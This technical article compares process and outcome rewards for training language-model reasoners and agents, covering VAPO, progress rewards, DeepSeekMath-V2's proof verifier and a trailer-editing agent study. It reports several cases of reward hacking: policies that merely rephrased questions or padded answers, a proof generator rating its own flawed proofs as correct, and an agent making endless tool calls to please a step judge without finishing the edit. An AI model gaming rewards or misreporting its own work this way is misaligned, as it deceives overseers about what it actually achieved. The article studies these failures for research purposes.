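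The value function also gives credit for the repair. The expected reward after the flawed step is 0.40, so a repair that makes success certain has an advantage of 0.60, while a continuation that makes failure certain has an advantage of −0.40. With an outcome reward, the advantages are 0.35 and −0.65. The difference between repairing and failing is 1 either way, so the average push toward repairing the error is the same. The value function mainly makes the feedback less noisy, because the flawed step gets −0.25 every time instead of a mixture of 0.35 and −0.65.

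Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the same point more generally in *Rewarding Progress*. If the step rewards are the policy's own exact advantages, outcome rewards alone would give an equivalent update. The penalty also shrinks as the policy gets better at recovering. If the policy succeeds 85% of the time after the flawed step, the expected reward before the choice rises to 0.875 and the flawed step's advantage is only −0.025.

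### Why a PRM is different

A PRM that marks errors changes what the policy is trained to do, because it penalises an error even if the policy later repairs it. Suppose training subtracts 0.2 from the reward for taking the flawed step, whatever happens afterwards:

| Case | Success after the sound step | Success after the flawed step | Flawed step's advantage, outcome reward or exact value function | Flawed step's advantage with the added penalty |
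|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error is hard to repair | 90% | 40% | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| The error is easy to repair | 90% | 85% | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| A rough attempt works better than a cautious step | 50% | 60% | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last case, the policy might try a doubtful formula, find that it fails for small numbers, and use the failure to work out the right one. The outcome reward encourages this, but the PRM's penalty discourages it. In the other two cases, the flawed step is the worse choice even without the penalty, so the penalty only strengthens the incentive to avoid it. That could help a developer who wants sound derivations as well as correct answers.

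How strongly a real PRM penalises repaired errors depends on its labels. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels may give an easily repaired error quite a high score. Xie and colleagues' corrections to these labels help a PRM find errors, but also make it more likely to penalise errors the policy would have fixed. A PRM trained only on steps up to the first error may even give the repair a low score.

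### Can a value model learn the right values?

The numerical test assumes exact values, which DeepSeek doubted a model could learn. Its evidence came partly from a failed attempt at Monte Carlo tree search, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes alongside the PRM trial. DeepSeek divided answers into smaller parts and used a value model to guide a search through possible continuations. It then trained the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

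DeepSeek's tree search had two problems. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position offers moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, which could leave it stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model that guided every step was also hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve answers at inference time with a value model trained in advance, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains a major challenge. It published no figures for the trial. The difficulty of training a value model is also different from Moonshot's problem, which would arise even with perfect values.

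In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how inaccurate a value model can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH with PPO and estimated the true value of each partial solution from 256 continuations. When they sampled five possible next steps, PPO's value model picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors were also larger later in the solution. The value model had looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

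VinePPO replaces PPO's value model with the average result of nine continuations from each step. It achieved higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's, but VinePPO needed far fewer rounds and matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. If accurate values harmed learning, VinePPO should have done worse. But the policies wrote fairly short solutions, so there was less self-correction to lose.

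### Repairing the value model for long reasoning

ByteDance tested value models on long chains of thought. With ordinary PPO, the policy's answers quickly became much shorter and its AIME score fell. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to two faults.

One cause was the value model's starting point, which is often a copy of a reward model. The reward model has learned to score only complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the value model's predictions rise as an answer gets longer, even if the reasoning is no better. PPO adds up these rises when it calculates the advantage. The earliest tokens therefore get the most undeserved credit, which makes the answers shorter.

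The other fault was in how PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens. If δₜ is the change in predicted value at token t, plus any reward received there, the advantage is:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 1, the value model's predictions after token t cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the prediction at token t. With the usual setting of 0.95, the final reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so in a chain of several thousand tokens, most of the feedback comes from the value model's predictions. DeepSeek found that on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1.

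The ByteDance team trained the value model on a fixed policy's answers before starting reinforcement learning, and set λ to 1 for the value model while keeping it lower for the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, these changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 41.9, compared with 35.8 for GRPO. When the limit was doubled, the modified method scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. But it was no better than GRPO on a set of graduate-level science questions.

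*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, added further changes. One adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1 ÷ (0.05 × l)

A 100-token answer gets a λ of 0.8, and an 8,000-token answer gets 0.9975. In the longer answer, the final reward's weight 100 tokens earlier is then about 0.78 instead of 0.006. It still fades to almost nothing by the start of the chain, so the earliest tokens depend on the value model's predictions. The paper compares these results on the 2024 AIME, all with the same 32-billion-parameter base model:

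| Method | Value model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Yes | 5 |
| VAPO without training the value model in advance | Yes | 11 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method | No | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved relative of GRPO | No | 50 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is not due to its value model alone, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers and scored 54 without that change. Still, the result is strong evidence that a value model can work in long reasoning. VAPO's answers also grew longer during training than DAPO's, the opposite of what one would expect if the value model were discouraging long attempts. Its policy became less varied late in training, which could limit exploration, although the paper reports little effect on performance.

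In a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*), Patel raised DeepSeek's doubt with Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggesting that intermediate values might be hard to learn, partly because a model may pursue a wrong idea and then go back. Sutskever replied that this "sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning" and said he expected value functions to become useful. He gave the example of a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach before concluding that it is unpromising. A value function could then penalise the original choice without waiting for a final answer. This is close to the penalty that worried Moonshot, but Sutskever considers it an advantage. He also said that developers can achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly. These are opinions, but ByteDance's experiments support the view that intermediate values can be learned.

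### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of reaching the correct answer. They note that a policy may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to find a solution. With this reward, an error that lowers the chance of success from 65% to 40% scores −0.25, and a repair that restores it to 65% scores +0.25, so the two cancel out. A PRM that only penalises errors would leave the policy with a net penalty.

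The policy's own exact advantages add nothing to outcome rewards, so the team measures progress using another policy, called the prover. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because a very weak one fails from nearly every step, good or bad, and a very strong one nearly always succeeds. When the team instead rewarded a strong prover's success rate, the trained policies only rephrased the question, which earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

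One possible prover makes K attempts from each step and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K at 4, steps with success rates of 20% and 5% become 59% and 19%, so the difference grows from 15 points to about 40. Steps at 90% and 40% become almost 100% and 87%, so the difference shrinks from 50 points to 13. This prover therefore separates good steps from bad ones more clearly on hard problems, and penalises errors less when a few attempts can fix them.

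The team trained models to predict progress, then used the scores and an outcome reward to train Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 6% higher than with an outcome reward model alone, and training was five to six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, so the prover doesn't have to be stronger than the policy it helps to train.

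Progress rewards also seem to have helped exploration. Given 64 or more attempts at each problem, the smaller policy trained with only the outcome reward model found correct answers to fewer problems than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. The policy trained with progress rewards solved more than either. One likely reason is that a progress reward can reinforce the useful steps in a failed answer. The comparison did not include an answer checker, though, and the team did not measure how often the policies corrected their own mistakes.

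### Tests of self-correction

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) comes closest to testing this directly. It proposes a conditional reward model, which ties step scores more closely to the final result, and compares it with an ordinary PRM and another step scorer in training runs without an answer checker. It measures self-reflection by counting phrases such as "let's check" per thousand tokens. Self-reflection and accuracy on 500 MATH problems both rose during training with the conditional model. With the other two scorers, self-reflection grew little or not at all, and accuracy collapsed early.

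This fits the concern about PRMs but doesn't establish it. A policy whose accuracy has collapsed may stop reflecting because it has stopped reasoning, and reward hacking could cause both. Counting phrases is also a weak measure of whether the policy fixes real mistakes. A better test would train the same long-reasoning policy with an answer checker, once with a penalty for wrong steps and once without, and count how many errors each version makes and repairs.

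A process reward can also encourage self-correction if a developer designs it for that purpose. *R2-Write* (2026) used one to improve how an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reflects on and revises its writing. The paper tested whether the model identified a real problem, suggested a suitable revision and then made it. The process reward substantially improved the model's scores on this test and shortened its reasoning by 20%, while keeping the gains in writing quality from ordinary reinforcement learning. Less text about checking therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse self-correction. But this reward targeted good revisions, so the result is little evidence of how a PRM that penalises every mathematical error would affect self-correction.

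*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes a compromise for mathematics. In a correct answer, right steps earn a small bonus and wrong steps an equal penalty. The size of both depends on how well the policy already does on the question. Both are small on hard questions, so a policy that makes a mistake and recovers loses little. Once the policy solves the question reliably, the penalty grows and training puts more weight on avoiding wrong steps. If every answer in the group is wrong, the method uses only the outcome reward, which provides no learning signal in that case. The method therefore gives no feedback on the questions where a good PRM could help most.

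## Where are process rewards still used?

Developers still use PRMs to rank answers, guide searches and filter data, all uses in which the policy does not train directly against the scores. During training, process rewards are most useful where an answer checker works badly. Proofs have no short answer to check, and an AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result.

### Ranking, search and filtering

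Ranking finished answers with a PRM avoids reward hacking, and the PRM stays up to date as long as the developer keeps the same policy. But bad labels can still make the rankings less accurate, and the benefit over a majority vote can be small, as Qwen's tests showed.

In a search, a PRM's scores determine which unfinished attempts get more computation. *M²-Miner* (2026) uses a PRM to collect training data for agents that operate phone apps. A tree search explores possible actions, and a 72-billion-parameter model classifies the task as successful, impossible or still under way. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If the task is still under way, a 7-billion-parameter PRM assesses whether the current state is valid, and its score for the word "valid" becomes the reward that guides the search.

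This setting avoids several of the usual obstacles. Each action on the phone is a separate step, so nobody has to decide how to divide the text into steps. The PRM also has no influence once the outcome is clear, so its mistakes mostly waste computation or end a promising attempt early.

Filtering training data carries more risk, because the policy imitates whatever passes the filter, including bad solutions that the PRM misses. One round of filtering gives the policy little opportunity to exploit the PRM's errors. But if a developer keeps generating solutions with the improved policy and filtering them with the same PRM, the repeated filtering slowly trains the policy against the PRM.

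### DeepSeek's verifier for proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but in November 2025 it returned to them with a learned scorer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier, a language model that reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it a single grade. The verifier judges the reasoning, which R1's answer checker could not do, but it is not a step-by-step PRM because it doesn't score each step separately.

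The team argues that rewarding final answers had reached its limits, because it does not catch bad reasoning and does not work for many proofs. Models trained on final answers were also poor at evaluating proofs, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 proof problems from online archives of mathematics competitions and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of these proofs:

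- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict the grades. If s is the expert's grade and s′ is the verifier's, the reward is:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the expert graded a proof 0.5 and the verifier gives it 1, the verifier receives a reward of 0.5. It receives no reward if it leaves out the required summary of problems or the grade.

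With this reward alone, the verifier could grade a bad proof correctly, list problems that didn't exist, and still receive full reward. To prevent this, the team added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's critiques, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so listing false problems lowered the reward.

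The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The meta-verifier that gave these scores had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise could reflect critiques that score higher without being better.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

The team then used the verifier's grade as the reward for a second model, the generator, which writes the proofs. At first, when the generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

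The team therefore made it write a critique of its own proof and rewarded both parts. For an answer in the right format, the reward is:

R = 0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × R_score × (quality of the self-critique)

R_score now compares the generator's grade for its own proof with the verifier's. The highest reward in each case, if the self-critique gets a perfect quality score, is:

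| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever grade its proof gets, the generator receives a higher reward for assessing it honestly, but fixing the proof raises the reward more. A generator that finds a gap can report it and receive 0.62, or repair it and receive 1. The reward therefore encourages self-correction directly, whereas a PRM that penalises every wrong step may discourage it. The generator also has little to gain from the empty replies that PRMs wrongly rewarded in other experiments, since these should get a grade of 0 and so a reward of at most 0.24.

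### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labelling by hand took longer. The team first used the verifier to suggest problems for experts to review, and then automated the whole process:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the critique counts only if most of them confirm it.
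3. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest grade that any critique gave, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no critique holds up, the proof gets a 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Running the verifier many times makes up for its weakness on any single attempt. If it detects a subtle error only 20% of the time, 16 independent critiques have a 97% chance of detecting the error at least once and an 86% chance of detecting it at least twice. Meta-verification helps too, because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

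Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that these agreed well with expert judgement. However, a proof still gets a 1 if the verifier never detects its error. If the generator keeps producing that kind of error, the next verifier, trained on these labels, will learn to accept it.

In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then used it as the starting point for the generator. For the next round, they combined the skills of both in one model and trained it as the new verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* had cited retraining as a reason to avoid learned scorers, but DeepSeek built this method around retraining, presumably because it had no answer checker to use instead.

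### How well the proof verifier worked

Human experts graded the model's best proofs from three competitions. It fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 4 of the 6 at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

These results are good evidence that the generator had not simply learned to fool the verifier. The experts read the proofs that the verifier rated highest, where successful exploits would be most likely to appear. The proofs for the problems they judged fully solved had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. On the problems the model failed to solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

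On 91 easier problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but this comparison is less convincing because the model's own verifier did the grading. The generator had trained against earlier versions of that verifier, which gave it an advantage.

The competition results also depended on a large search. For each problem, the generator wrote 64 proofs, then acted as the verifier and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in all. The program picked the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and had the generator write an improved proof for every pair. It repeated this up to 16 times. Because the generator did both jobs, it is hard to separate the verifier's contribution to training from the effect of the extra computation.

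Grading whole proofs removes the need to define a step, but it also means that individual steps aren't rewarded separately. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned judge of reasoning can work as a training reward, which goes against the broad form of DeepSeek's earlier objection. It doesn't show whether rewarding individual steps works.

### Proofs that a computer checks step by step

Step rewards are much easier to obtain when the policy writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof consists largely of commands called tactics, each of which transforms the statement still to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards each tactic based on the result of Lean's check, and also rewards the whole proof.

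Lean removes most of the obstacles that DeepSeek listed. The language defines the steps, labeling them takes only the time to run the checker, and the checker doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. The checker also rejects false steps even if they are written in a confident style.

For each tactic, the method computes:

advantage = tactic's reward − average whole-proof reward in the group

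Suppose a valid tactic earns 1, an invalid one earns 0, and one of four attempted proofs succeeds. Subtracting the success rate of 0.25 from each reward gives a valid tactic +0.75 and an invalid one −0.25. If three of the four proofs succeed, the values become +0.25 and −0.75, so invalid tactics receive a larger penalty on easy problems.

If all four proofs fail, the average is zero and every valid tactic gets +1. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so this could help a lot on hard problems. But a policy could in principle collect rewards for valid tactics that bring the proof no closer, much as other policies padded their answers with easy steps. Exact labels prevent false steps from earning reward, but the developer still has to design a reward that favours progress.

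### Agents that use tools

In each turn, an agent calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, so a turn is a natural step to reward. Judging the turns is harder, and agreement between language models and human annotators on AgentProcessBench was low. But there is a stronger case for process rewards here than in mathematics, because a single reward for the outcome may have to cover dozens of decisions.

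In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested process rewards on agents that edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept six of the films for testing. The tasks follow four stages of an editor's work:

- Content Selection: choosing the shots
- Narrative Sequencing: putting them in order
- Rough Cut: deciding where each clip starts and ends
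- Fine Cut: adding sound and transitions

Before training, the agent took about 15 to 22 turns on average on the first three kinds of task and 87 on Fine Cut.

The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 50 updates. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times, and the average became the process reward. The outcome reward came from comparisons with the real trailer, from Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment of the result, or from both, depending on the task. The advantage for a turn was:

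A = A_outcome + λ × A_process

A_process measures how many standard deviations a turn's score is above or below the average for the same turn number in other attempts at the task. Its weight, λ, started at 0.5. In an attempt with an outcome advantage of −0.5, a turn two standard deviations above average gets a combined advantage of +0.5, and a turn one standard deviation below average gets −1. Training can therefore reinforce a good decision in a failed attempt.

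### The process reward rose while the work got worse

The team compared three versions. One used only the outcome reward, one kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and one reduced λ to zero between updates 20 and 30. These are some of the average scores on the test films:

| Training | Content Selection | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All four kinds of task | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
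| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more frames, reasoned at greater length and called tools about 166 times per task, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. Each of these actions could look sensible to the judge, but the agent often kept gathering evidence until it hit a limit, without delivering an edit. Its Content Selection score was about the same as the 0.478 for selecting every available shot.

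The agent learned to take too many turns even though each turn got credit only for its own process score. The judge rewarded careful work on each turn, and only the outcome reward depended on finishing. So this exploit did not come from adding up step scores, as several failures in mathematics did.

Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit and avoided most of the damage. On Fine Cut, this version scored 45.4% higher than training on outcomes alone. It also did somewhat better on Narrative Sequencing (0.552 against 0.500), but slightly worse on the other two kinds of task.

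Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut gained most because its attempts mix good and bad decisions. A single reward for a whole attempt is less informative when good and bad turns are mixed. The process judge rated 16.7% of the starting model's Fine Cut turns as positive and 35.8% as negative, while on the other tasks positive turns outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. The explanation is plausible, but Fine Cut also had the longest attempts and a different scoring method, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

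The result needs repeating on other tasks. The test set contained only 26 Fine Cut tasks, and the team averaged four evaluations of each trained model, which does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all the Fine Cut scores, and the process judge was another model from the same family, so the two may share biases that human editors do not have.

The schedule is also hard to choose in advance. The team picked updates 20 to 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a developer with a different model or task might need a failed run to find the right schedule. Still, reducing the weight is an easy safeguard that doesn't require retraining the judge.

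Even finer feedback did not help. The team tried training the agent to match each token to the output of a frozen copy of the starting model that was given extra information. When the copy was given reference answers, the agent's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the starting model's. When it was given suggestions for each turn, the agent's score fell to 0.044, and its average attempt shrank from about 42 turns to 12.

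Other research on agents is divided. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which agents that operate software interfaces did better with step-level progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone. They also cite a 2026 paper arguing that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks if the agent explores widely.

### Process rewards in production models

The Chinese developer MiniMax used process rewards to train M2.5, a released model. *Forge* (2026), a February post about the model's training system, describes agents working with up to 200,000 tokens of context, where one result can depend on thousands of actions. MiniMax considered a reward at the end too sparse for such long tasks, so it added feedback on intermediate behaviour, such as penalties for mixing languages and for certain errors in calling tools.

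These penalties assess much less than a PRM does. A program can usually detect a malformed tool call, so this part of the reward needs no expert labels and gives the policy little to exploit. It also doesn't go out of date when the policy's reasoning changes. But it doesn't measure whether a well-formed call was a good idea. R1's language reward had a similar aim to these penalties.

MiniMax also rewarded agents for finishing tasks quickly, to encourage them to run tools in parallel. This could help prevent the kind of overwork seen in the video-editing study, since extra calls usually take extra time. MiniMax found process rewards practical at scale, and reports stable training and gains in ability. But it reports no comparison with a run that left out the process reward, so it's unclear how much the reward helped.

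In its own evaluations, MiniMax does more than check for errors. For office work such as reports and spreadsheets, it compares pairs of attempts on the quality of the finished work and on how professionally the agent went about it. By MiniMax's description, this judgement of the process is part of an evaluation, not a training reward.

Ant Group, another Chinese company, has described something closer to a PRM. According to a copy of the model card for *Ring-2.5-1T*, its trillion-parameter reasoning model, Ant added "dense rewards" for the rigour of the reasoning to the usual rewards for checkable answers. Ant credits them with bringing the model to gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International and China Mathematical Olympiads. Rigour matters a great deal in olympiad proofs, so this fits the pattern of using process rewards where a final answer is not enough. But the score does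 not separate the effect of those rewards from that of the rest of the training.

Ant's later publications leave the importance of these rewards uncertain. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. It reports strong results on seven maths benchmarks and clear, readable solutions, and concludes that scaling did not require complex engineering or human-designed rules. The model card for *Ring-2.6-1T*, from Ant's open-model group inclusionAI, emphasises generating answers and updating the policy in parallel during training. It does not mention dense or process rewards, though the card is short and may omit them.
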